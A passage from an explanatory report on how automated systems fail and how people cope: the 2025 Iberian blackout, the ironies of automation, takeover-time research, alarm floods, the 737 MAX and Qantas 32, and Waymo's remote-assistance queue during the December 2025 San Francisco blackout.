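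Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol. They reconnected lines to tie the grid together more tightly (ten 400 kV lines, by Bialek's count), reduced exports to France and set the direct-current link between the countries to carry a fixed amount of power. The oscillations died away, but the extra lines produced reactive power, and the network absorbed less of it because each line carried less power. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because voltage was dipping during the oscillations.

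These measures were defensible, because oscillations can themselves break up a grid, and the measures damped them. They also may not have started the cascade on their own. Albustami and Taha simulated hundreds of possible effects of single events on four test grids, and neither reducing exports nor reconnecting lines tripped another plant. Export reductions used up at most 7% of any plant's remaining voltage margin. Disconnecting reactors or reducing the output of plants at fixed power factor was much more dangerous. The test grids were not models of Spain's grid, but the results suggest that the measures left it more vulnerable to other disturbances.

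At 12:32, an operator looking at the main readings would have thought the problem was solved, because voltage on the 400 kV network was below 420 kV and there was no notable oscillation. According to the part of the panel's report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), none of the earlier oscillations had met the European criteria for a reportable incident.

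### The final 80 seconds

The table is based on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and the more precise times in the trade magazine *Modern Power Systems*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise quickly; large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW over the next 48 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of wind and solar generation |
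| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:20.5 | The alternating-current link to Morocco trips |
| 12:33:21.5 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips and the Iberian grid collapses |

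The 500 MW fall in output mattered mainly because the plants also absorbed less reactive power. Albustami and Taha calculate that, at a power factor of 0.98, the plants would have stopped absorbing about 100 MVAr. The Granada trip removed another 165 MVAr of absorption and the Badajoz trips about 200. Each trip raised the voltage at other plants, whose protection systems then disconnected them too. The lost generation also lowered the frequency.

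Before the Granada trip, the nearby 400 kV network was at 417.9 kV, below even Portugal's limit. The relay that operated measured the 220 kV side of a transformer, where the voltage could be too high while the main grid still looked normal. Operators watching the main grid had accurate instruments but were looking in the wrong place to detect this.

After the trip at Granada, 19 seconds passed before the next major trip. An operator would have needed that time just to notice the change and decide what it meant. The panel found manual voltage control too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that responds automatically, such as generators, power-electronic compensators and direct-current links in a suitable mode, could have limited the voltage rise. High voltage in Spain lasted only 16 seconds, about half the minimum duration for a voltage violation under European rules.

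### Reactors, relays and rooftop panels

At 12:32, operators had about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity connected, according to ENTSO-E. They had been connecting reactors until then to steady the voltage, but could not connect the rest in time. Someone had to decide on each connection and then carry it out. With hindsight, operators could have used the ten minutes after the second oscillation to connect more. But voltage had just dipped low enough that they had disconnected some reactors, and another oscillation might have made it dip again.

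The conventional generators helped less than the schedule suggested. The trade magazine POWER reports that several delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. The rule did not specify how fast generators had to respond, and those that fell short paid no penalty. Red Eléctrica calculated the required amounts afterwards, for payments and monthly reports, so operators could not check in real time whether the plants they depended on were delivering.

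Spain's wide voltage range made every shortfall more dangerous. Its 400 kV network could run at up to 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left a margin of at most 5 kV. Some owners had set their protection to trip below the required level, or without the delay needed to ride out a brief rise. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that at least ten disconnections breached requirements. The exact number is uncertain because many plants had no recordings of their own trips. The panel says the missing recordings prevented it from identifying the cause in those cases (quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’*, 2026).

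Small rooftop solar systems were even harder to observe, because neither Red Eléctrica nor the local network companies could monitor or control most systems below 1 MW. When high voltage disconnects a rooftop system, the house starts drawing power from the grid, which operators see as rising demand. Net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW in the minute before the Granada trip. Records from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, link such disconnections to rises in transmission voltage. The panel could not determine how much of the 317 MW came from these disconnections.

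### Load shedding against the wrong failure

Automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal worked as designed. Like the British scheme in 2019, it responded to falling frequency.

In 2025, generation was short because high voltage kept disconnecting generators, and shedding load raises voltage. The disconnected customers stop absorbing reactive power, and the lines that served them carry less current and so absorb less too. Bialek describes a loop in which load shedding raised the voltage, more generators tripped and the frequency fell further. In Ohio in 2003, by contrast, disconnecting customers would have relieved overloaded lines and raised a voltage that was too low.

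Load shedding probably did not change the outcome, since Spain and Portugal were already losing synchronism when it began. But its designers had assumed that a dangerous fall in frequency would start with generation lost for some reason other than high voltage, and that disconnecting some customers would stop the fall by leaving more power for the rest. According to POWER, the panel found that existing defence plans could not stop a fast cascade driven by high voltage. A European investigation later found that overvoltage had also caused a blackout in North Macedonia, Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026.

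### What would have stopped it

The panel's simulations indicate that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with Europe, although some commentators blamed the blackout on solar panels' lack of the heavy spinning parts that provide it. Inertia does not absorb reactive power, and the trips were weakening the forces that hold generators in step too quickly for it to help. Conventional power stations could still have helped by controlling voltage. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that doubling the links abroad would not have prevented the blackout either, in a report carried by The Sun Malaysia.

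The speed at which a grid can absorb reactive power matters more than its total capacity to do so. In one of Albustami and Taha's test grids, disconnecting a large load tripped four plants. The plants' own controls prevented all four trips by absorbing an extra 73 MVAr, while 400 MVAr of manually switched reactors made no difference within the one-second window. A similar remedy on a simulated British grid caused only a short delay, and 12 plants tripped after the window ended. Preventing those later trips took up to twice as much reactive power.

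Albustami and Taha also tested letting the renewable plants respond to voltage. In the worst events on three of their grids, this reduced the number of plants tripped by overvoltage protection from 11 to 2, from 4 to 0 and from 17 to 1. They tested the method only against simulations, but the result supports the panel's recommendation that plants use voltage control wherever possible.

The panel also recommends faster or automatic reactors, a common European voltage range, limits on how quickly plants at fixed power factor may change their output, and monitoring of the fast reactive power still available. Plant owners would have to align their protection settings with the rules, and small solar systems would have to stay connected through brief voltage rises. New defence plans would account for voltage as well as frequency. Operators would still supervise the grid, but equipment would respond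 to problems in the last minute before a collapse.

### Who was responsible

Red Eléctrica has blamed power stations for not absorbing the reactive power that the rules required, and the electricity companies have answered that Red Eléctrica scheduled too few of them. Both claims have some support. A committee set up by the Spanish government found that Red Eléctrica had planned for ten voltage-controlling plants, and that the number finally running was the lowest of the year, according to El Español's *La CNMC prepara expedientes sancionadores para los posibles responsables del 'gran apagón'* (2026). The expert panel confirmed that several plants fell short of their reactive power targets. Assigning liability was outside its remit, so it did not rule on whether they had broken the law.

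Owners of renewable plants that ran at a fixed power factor have a different defence, which is that they were following the regulations. The panel identified this practice as one of the causes. Bialek thinks Spain built renewable plants quickly but did not adapt its controls to them as successfully as Portugal, Britain and Ireland had. That puts much of the responsibility on the people who wrote the rules.

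The political parties drew opposite conclusions from a Senate inquiry. The opposition People's Party held the energy minister and the head of Red Eléctrica's parent company directly responsible. It said recordings of calls between operators in the months, weeks and hours before the blackout showed that the problems were well known. The governing Socialists described a systemic event with many causes, as Libertad Digital's *Lluvia de expedientes de la CNMC por el apagón* (2026) reports. The People's Party has an obvious interest in its reading, but if it is right about the calls, operators had recognised the danger long before 28 April and nobody with the power to change the rules acted on it.

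In April 2026 the Spanish energy regulator, the CNMC, opened a case against Red Eléctrica for an alleged "very serious" breach, which carries a maximum fine of €60 million. It also opened 19 cases against power plants for alleged serious breaches. Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Eléctrica* (2026) adds that the CNMC does not regard the alleged breaches as proof of who caused the blackout. A month earlier, the CNMC had concluded that existing rules and tools could have prevented the blackout.

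The cases are still open. The first proposed fines are for minor breaches and cannot exceed €600,000 each, Qué! reported on 3 December 2026 in *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). The regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and is leaving Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

### What has changed since

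In June 2025 Spain changed its rules to let renewable plants control voltage, as PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* reports, and Red Eléctrica has begun to authorise plants to do so. This adds fast voltage control in the south-west, where the grid lacked it, using inverters the plants already have. In October 2026 the CNMC reprimanded Red Eléctrica for poor coordination and opened a review of its protocols, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC apercibe a Red Eléctrica por fallos de coordinación* (2026).

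Red Eléctrica has also relied more on gas plants to stabilise the grid, which costs more. In November 2026 the CNMC cut the company's performance payment for 2025 by 84%, citing increased gas use and forecasting errors, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). It is also investigating whether the company chose the wrong mix of plants on the day of the blackout. The two positions are consistent if there was a cheaper way to keep the grid safe, but a planner deciding how many plants to run the next day could reasonably feel pressure both to run more and to run fewer.

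### The margin before the collapse

The operator in the earlier example, who needed 13 minutes to respond, could have responded four times in the hour after FirstEnergy lost its first critical line. FirstEnergy's operators took most of that hour to detect the problem. A reliable check that the alarm software was working would have saved much of that time, and ordinary measures might then have been enough.

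An alarm at 12:32 on 28 April 2025 would not have given Spanish operators enough time to respond. Different human decisions could have helped earlier, when Red Eléctrica chose not to replace the missing generator, when regulators left renewable plants at a fixed power factor, and perhaps in the ten minutes after the oscillations ended. Voltage was within its limits at each of these points, so nothing forced a different choice.

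In both 2003 and 2025, readings within limits were poor evidence that the grid was safe. FirstEnergy's remaining lines were within their ratings after the first one failed, but the grid could no longer withstand another loss. In Spain, the grid had little fast control left to keep voltage normal at 12:32, even though the voltage was normal at that moment. Grid companies already know how to calculate whether the remaining lines can withstand another loss, but FirstEnergy and MISO failed to do so that afternoon. It is harder to calculate how much voltage control remains because that depends on conditions inside each plant. Albustami and Taha's method lacked the data to assess 98% of the plants when it used only measurements available on the transmission grid, but it could assess all of them with voltage readings from inside the plants.

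## How people perform when automation suddenly fails

Once the final voltage rise had begun in Spain, no operator could have stopped it by hand. Many failures leave more time, and the outcome then depends on how well people notice the failure, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. Researchers have measured how fast people act much more thoroughly than how well they understand the failure. Some of the best evidence comes from drivers and pilots supervising automatic systems.

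### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder. When machines do the routine work, operators lose their everyday practice, and the first task they do by hand in months may be the plant's most difficult.

Failures are hard to notice because people are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and someone has to notice if the alarm fails, as one did in Ohio in 2003. Making operators keep a log of readings does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

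Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Suppose a tank has a slowly growing leak, and a controller keeps the level constant by opening the inlet valve a little further each minute. The level looks normal for an hour, until the valve is fully open and the tank starts to drain. An operator who watches only the level has lost an hour in which to respond.

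To understand a failure, operators need to know what the process was doing beforehand. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the process was behaving. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automated system has to act without that knowledge.

Operators need knowledge to choose a response, but they may not have used it since training. Written procedures help with foreseen faults, but companies expect operators to handle what the procedures don't cover. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

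Operators also lose manual control skills without practice. When moving a process to a new level, an unpractised operator overshoots and corrects repeatedly, where a practised one would make the change smoothly with few adjustments. During a failure, the unpractised operator cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on a modest set of studies. She reported a concern that automated plants in 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Most of those people have since retired. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

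Bainbridge recommended some hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice at work. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

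### Takeover times in automated cars

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. In these studies, the car drives itself until it meets something it cannot handle, such as two crashed vehicles blocking the lane. Researchers then time how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button. The average across 520 results was 2.72 seconds, and group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

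Drivers who were holding a device needed 1.33 seconds longer to take over than those who were not. In the few studies that compared types of warning, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual warning. Drivers were also one second faster the second time they took over. Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the recorded times come from drivers who had just practised, unlike an operator facing the first serious failure in years.

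Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers use the extra time to check the mirrors and adjust their posture. A fast takeover is therefore not always a good one, and several studies found that hurried drivers braked or steered dangerously. According to an earlier review they cite, a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take over successfully. That is more than twice the average time drivers needed to make their first move.

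The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted. Among those who do react, the slowest are in the most danger. Suppose takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.35 seconds and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one driver in 80 would then need more than 7 seconds.

Above all, these experiments hardly test diagnosis. A driver who looks up and sees a crashed car knows what is wrong, and can only brake or steer. Having to allow for other road users still raised the time predicted by Zhang and colleagues' model from 2.15 to 2.58 seconds. Zhang and colleagues excluded studies that gave drivers several signals at different moments, because they could not tell which signal a driver had reacted to. But a failing power grid or aircraft produces many signals at different moments, and operators have to work out which ones matter.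 FirstEnergy's operators could have picked up a telephone in seconds, but after their alarm software failed, they took nearly an hour and a half to realise that the computer system was not updating.

Diagnosis looks quite different from a driver's reaction. *Making your Automation a Better Team Player* (Nolan, 2023) quotes a study which found that software engineers began by looking widely across the system for clues, then formed, tested and abandoned several hypotheses. Nolan warns that a specific suggestion tends to make people think of fewer alternatives. She therefore recommends that a written procedure describe a fault as something that has caused the alarm before, and explain how to check for it, rather than name it as the cause.

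### Does more automation make recovery worse?

If Bainbridge was right, more automation should improve normal operation but make people cope worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A machine at the lowest degree might only gather information, while at higher degrees it also interprets it, chooses an action or carries out the action.

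The experiments used very different tasks, so the researchers compared rankings instead of raw scores. On their scale, +1 means performance consistently improved as automation increased, and −1 means it consistently got worse. The average was +0.51 for normal operation (16 studies) and −0.34 for performance after the automation had broken down (nine studies).

Recovery seemed to suffer most when a machine went beyond analysing the situation to choosing the action, but the figure for this, −0.90, appears to rest on only two experiments. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, one of the 18, instead found that recovery suffered when people no longer carried out the task themselves. Their awareness of the situation improved when the machine made the decision. The general trade-off therefore has better support than any rule about where to stop automating.

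Most of these experiments tested students, but Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. More automation increased the crews' awareness of the situation, and the predicted harm to their handling of failures did not appear.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who conducted the meta-analysis, were not persuaded. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, they pointed out that the automation in this experiment, a computer system that guided crews through procedures, never failed. The fault was a plant valve that did not close, and a working guide might well help a crew deal with that. The study also had few crews and no measure of normal performance, and the crews' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect. But Wickens and colleagues acknowledged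 that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they left the question open for such studies.

Their main objection is fair, but infrastructure operators face both kinds of failure. In Ohio in 2003 the control room's software failed, while in Spain in 2025 the trouble was on the grid. The evidence that more automation leaves people worse off is much stronger for control room software failures than for grid failures.

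More laboratory studies of simple tasks may not settle the matter. In an exchange before their simulator study appeared, Jamieson and Skraaning took up Perrow's view that simple and complex systems differ in kind. If so, results from one would be a poor guide to the other. The NRC draws on experiments with licensed crews, records of training sessions and studies of novices, and considers each source to have its own weaknesses. Findings about cars are also unsettled. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found partial automation gave drivers an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

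### Alarm floods

A serious failure usually sets off many alarms at once. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives the example of an alarm flood that starts when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The definition draws on the American standard ISA-18.2 and guidance from EEMUA, a British association of equipment users. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, EEMUA's guide, EEMUA 191, recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The international standard IEC 62682 sets almost the same targets (IChemE, 2021).

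The Energy Institute (2011) listed an average of 2,000 alarms a day in the power industry, against a recommended 144, and a peak of 350 in ten minutes. An operator who needs 30 seconds to read an alarm and decide what to do could handle only 20 of those 350 in that time. Human Factors 101 reports that investigators of one incident at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift.

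On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Operators shut most of them down but kept the catalytic cracking unit running. The outlet valve of one vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept filling the vessel with flammable liquid, which overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare. Those pipes were not designed for liquid. One broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, roughly five hours after the storm first disturbed the plant.

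HSE, Britain's safety regulator, counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among the failures, along with displays that gave no overview of the process. An overview might have shown that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it, which an operator could not easily have worked out from individual alarms. HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Its general guidance, *Why is alarm management an issue?*, calls for operators to be able to respond before the condition of the plant gets worse.

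Companies can reduce alarm floods by removing useless alarms, ranking the rest by urgency, or hiding those that a known fault is bound to set off. Hiding alarms works well for faults the designers anticipated. When a pump stops, for example, software can hide the low-flow alarms downstream because low flow is expected. But if the pump stopped because a pipe burst, the same rule hides evidence of the burst. The operator sees a single alarm that appears to explain everything and may restart the pump. Bainbridge similarly warned that displays ideal for normal conditions can camouflage abnormal ones. Operators should at least be able to call up the hidden alarms when the obvious explanation does not fit.

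### The 737 MAX and the assumed response time

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service with software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings met the air at too steep an angle. A false reading from one sensor could activate it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

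Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and act on it immediately. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* puts the assumed response at 4 seconds or less. This was one reason Boeing classed the failure as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The class determines how much protection the design, procedures and training must provide, so the optimistic assumption about pilots reduced the protection required of the aircraft itself.

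*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, criticised how Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the nose-down movement that a faulty sensor could cause. It found that Boeing had reproduced the movement in a simulator without the fault's other effects. In flight, the fault also set off the stall warning that shakes the captain's control column, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The problem was therefore much easier to diagnose in the simulator.

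Three crews encountered the fault, and each responded differently. The first, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, countered several nose-down movements before noticing the pattern. The captain switched off the motor that MCAS used, switched it back on, and switched it off again when the problem returned. The crew adjusted the trim by hand for the rest of the flight.

On the aircraft's next flight, another crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes. They only partly countered the last few, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold it level. Flight data suggest that they switched the motor back on shortly before MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

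These crews had minutes to respond, and one succeeded, so survival did not depend on responding within four seconds. The NTSB concluded that the accident crews lacked tools to identify the most effective response when faced with several competing alerts. It compared the accidents to Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after a series of failure messages that did not help the crew recognise that the airspeed sensors were blocked or find the right procedure.

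The NTSB also criticized the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, whose guidance let manufacturers assume pilots would respond appropriately but did not clearly explain how to account for multiple alerts. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers of other airliners recheck similar assumptions and that the FAA develop proper methods for testing them.

Boeing already had evidence against its assumed response time. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a simulator test in which one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". According to CBS News, the test took place in 2012 and six internal reports mentioned it, but nobody told the FAA or the airlines. One slow response reveals little about the average pilot, but a safety case must use a response time that nearly every pilot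 can meet, and this professional test pilot took more than twice as long as Boeing assumed.

### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst about four minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments tore through the wing and damaged wiring, fuel lines and hydraulics. The aircraft's monitoring system produced dozens of messages, many with procedures attached, and no checklist covered so many faults at once.

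The aircraft could still fly, so the crew stayed near the airport and spent about 50 minutes working through the messages. Some procedures called for moving fuel between tanks, but the crew doubted that the pipes were intact and left the fuel where it was. One pilot went into the cabin to look at the damage. When the software for calculating the landing distance returned no result, the crew revised the inputs and got a margin of about 100 metres. They landed nearly two hours after take-off, and none of the 469 people on board was hurt.

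The Qantas crew faced an alarm flood and an unfamiliar fault, but they had time to reason about both. There were also five pilots in the cockpit, because two senior captains were there for a routine check. A fire or a loss of control would have left the same people with far fewer options. The operators at Milford Haven had about five hours, but that was not enough without an overview of the process. Attempts to keep the unit running also contributed to the failure, whereas the Qantas crew could wait without making the damage much worse.

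### The weak part, or the only part that copes

Engineers who see people as the weak part of a system can cite many accidents. The NTSB refers to a 2002 study in which the FAA and the aviation industry called human performance the dominant factor in accidents. They wanted aircraft that made errors less likely and tolerated them better, which supports better design as much as more automation.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human factors too often treats variation in what people do as a liability. Companies try to control it with training, procedures, design and automation, but few of these would work unless people adapted them to the circumstances. The Qantas crew's decision about the fuel is a good example. O'Reilly's essay on cloud computing similarly argues that systems keep running most of the time because people can improvise.

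Accident records are a biased guide to this dispute because they seldom include the occasions when someone stepped in and nothing bad happened. The first Lion Air crew would probably be unknown if their aircraft had not crashed on its next flight. But their case also shows a danger in relying on improvisation, since a crew that works around a fault can leave it for another crew that may not manage to. After landing, the captain told an engineer about several of the alerts, and the aircraft took off again with the fault still there.

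Differences in the time available explain a good part of the disagreement. Drivers need two or three seconds to begin responding to an obstacle they can see, so people are a poor defence against failures that unfold in seconds. With an hour, an overview of the system and some spare staff, they can handle combinations of faults that no designer wrote down. The hardest cases last a few minutes, which is long enough to act but perhaps not to work out what is wrong. For these cases, Bainbridge suggested gaining time with responses that operators have practised until they are automatic. She added that this requires designers to understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. If a safety case still depends on a person acting within those few minutes, whoever prepares it should time ordinary crews facing all the alarms the fault would set off, and count the people who never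 respond.

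## Robotaxi fleets: when many vehicles need help at once

A robotaxi company has one person on call for dozens of cars, unlike a power grid's control room, which has several operators for one system. This arrangement works only while few of the cars need help at the same time. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 70 people on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one person for every 43 cars. In December 2025, during a blackout in San Francisco, so many Waymo cars requested help at once that some waited at dark intersections for an answer.

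### What a car asks and what a person can do

In remote assistance, a person at a distance helps an automated vehicle that is unsure how to proceed. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares it to phoning a friend. When Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about the practice, Waymo and the driverless truck company Aurora (2026) both replied that their staff advise the vehicles but do not drive them.

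Waymo calls these people agents, and they do not watch the cars continuously. When a car's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and an assignment system assigns it to a free agent certified for that kind of task. The agent might check whether the car is clean, confirm that it may proceed, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software then follows or rejects the advice, and the agent moves on to another car. In its reply to the senator, Waymo said that the average wait for advice is a matter of seconds and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers.

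Some companies let remote staff move a car as well as advise it. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Advice alone can also be unsafe. Markey's report cites an NTSB investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an agent gave the car incorrect information.

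When agents are busy, a lot depends on what the vehicle does while it waits. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that a car that has requested confirmation before crossing an intersection stays where it is until an agent responds. If the car loses its connection altogether, it can drive on and find a place to pull over. Aurora's trucks pull off the road when nobody answers, whatever the reason.

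### Why one person can cover many cars

Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute. If each of 3,000 cars sends a request every 50 minutes on average, then on average 60 requests arrive each minute and 30 agents are busy. If the requests have unrelated causes, more than 80 would arrive in fewer than one minute in a hundred, and 140 would almost never arrive in a minute. A manager with a year of such data might reasonably conclude that the company employs too many agents.

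A blackout gives many cars the same reason to request help. Suppose requests rise to 200 a minute for ten minutes, and the agents can handle 140 a minute. The queue grows by 60 cars a minute to 600, and the last car in it waits more than four minutes. Once requests return to 60 a minute, the agents need another 7.5 minutes to clear the queue.

That calculation leaves out the extra requests that waiting cars cause. A waiting car may block another robotaxi, whose software then requests help too. Suppose every five waiting cars cause one extra request a minute. At ordinary demand the agents can handle 80 more requests a minute than they receive, so 400 waiting cars would use up all the spare capacity. The surge has left at least 600 waiting, so the queue keeps growing after the surge ends. This would be a metastable failure, with blocked cars as the sustaining effect. The growth would slow as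 fewer cars remained free to get stuck, but by then much of the fleet would be out of service.

Blocking of this kind occurred in San Francisco. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, pointed to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and noted that freeing them may require helping certain cars first. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may clear a car to proceed while another robotaxi still blocks it. Smith has also seen poor systems across the industry for sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many, which could cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone.

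### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes asks a human agent to confirm that the car may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company adopted this check as a precaution in its early days and that the check had worked during smaller outages.

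The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for about five hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling cars back to its depots because some of its buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose far above their usual level, and responses slowed. At 5:46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle report in Mass Transit. Waymo suspended its service about ten minutes later.

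Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest manually, in at least 63 instances according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo's total counts each stop separately, even when one car made several, although SFCTA describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The total also includes ordinary stops, such as waiting behind another vehicle in heavy traffic.

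The count doesn't measure how long the cars blocked the road, and Waymo declined to say at a city hearing in March 2026. SFCTA reports that at least three of them hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters were blocked while responding to two fires, one at the substation. The head of the city's emergency department testified, in a hearing covered by Futurism, that city staff struggled to reach the company and that one waited on hold for nearly an hour. Waymo attributed the slow answers on its emergency line to the same surge in requests, which therefore also delayed calls from people who could see where the cars were causing trouble.

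Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if they made all the crossings between noon and the suspension of service, that would be only about 20 a minute, far below the 140 requests a minute that 70 agents could handle in the example. The requests may have come in a short burst, or each may have taken much longer than 30 seconds. Few agents may have held the right certificate or been free from work for other cities. Twenty available agents who needed a minute for each request could have handled only 20 a minute. Waymo treats the number of requests as a trade secret, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right or how many more agents would have been enough.

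Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". The timeline supports his view. Waymo had plenty of time to act, unlike Spain's grid operators in 2025, because the surge came five hours after the first dark signals. It could have reduced the number of cars in the area at any point, but the cars were handling the outage, and there is little warning of this kind of queue until requests exceed what the agents can handle.

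### Overloaded agents or lost connections

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives a different explanation. It reports that the blackout knocked out the 5G mobile network and the cars lost contact with their base. Most pulled over, but 63 stopped in intersections to wait for human commands. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service and blamed regulators for requiring a connection.

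Waymo's account fits the evidence better. Agents could not have received a surge of requests from cars that had no connection, and Waymo has consistently described such a surge, in a blog post three days after the blackout, a filing to its regulator and testimony to the city. The 63 retrievals also include cars that had parked out of the way of traffic. Some cars may still have lost their connection, and Waymo has not published the connection records for that evening that could settle this. Smith raised both possibilities before Waymo gave its explanation, and also suggested that the cars' software might have been rejecting the agents' advice.

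California's 2018 rules for driverless testing required a communication link with a remote operator, but that requirement does not oblige a car that loses its link to stay stopped in an intersection. Based on Waymo's description of its cars, losing the link might even have helped, because a disconnected car could look for a place to pull over, while a connected one stayed at the intersection waiting for a busy agent.

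### The fixes and the November floods

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a district as having a blackout, so the cars there can cross dark intersections with fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo told the city that it had given its emergency line staff more training and set up a system for ranking problems by urgency. It would not say when it would have the capacity to answer faster.

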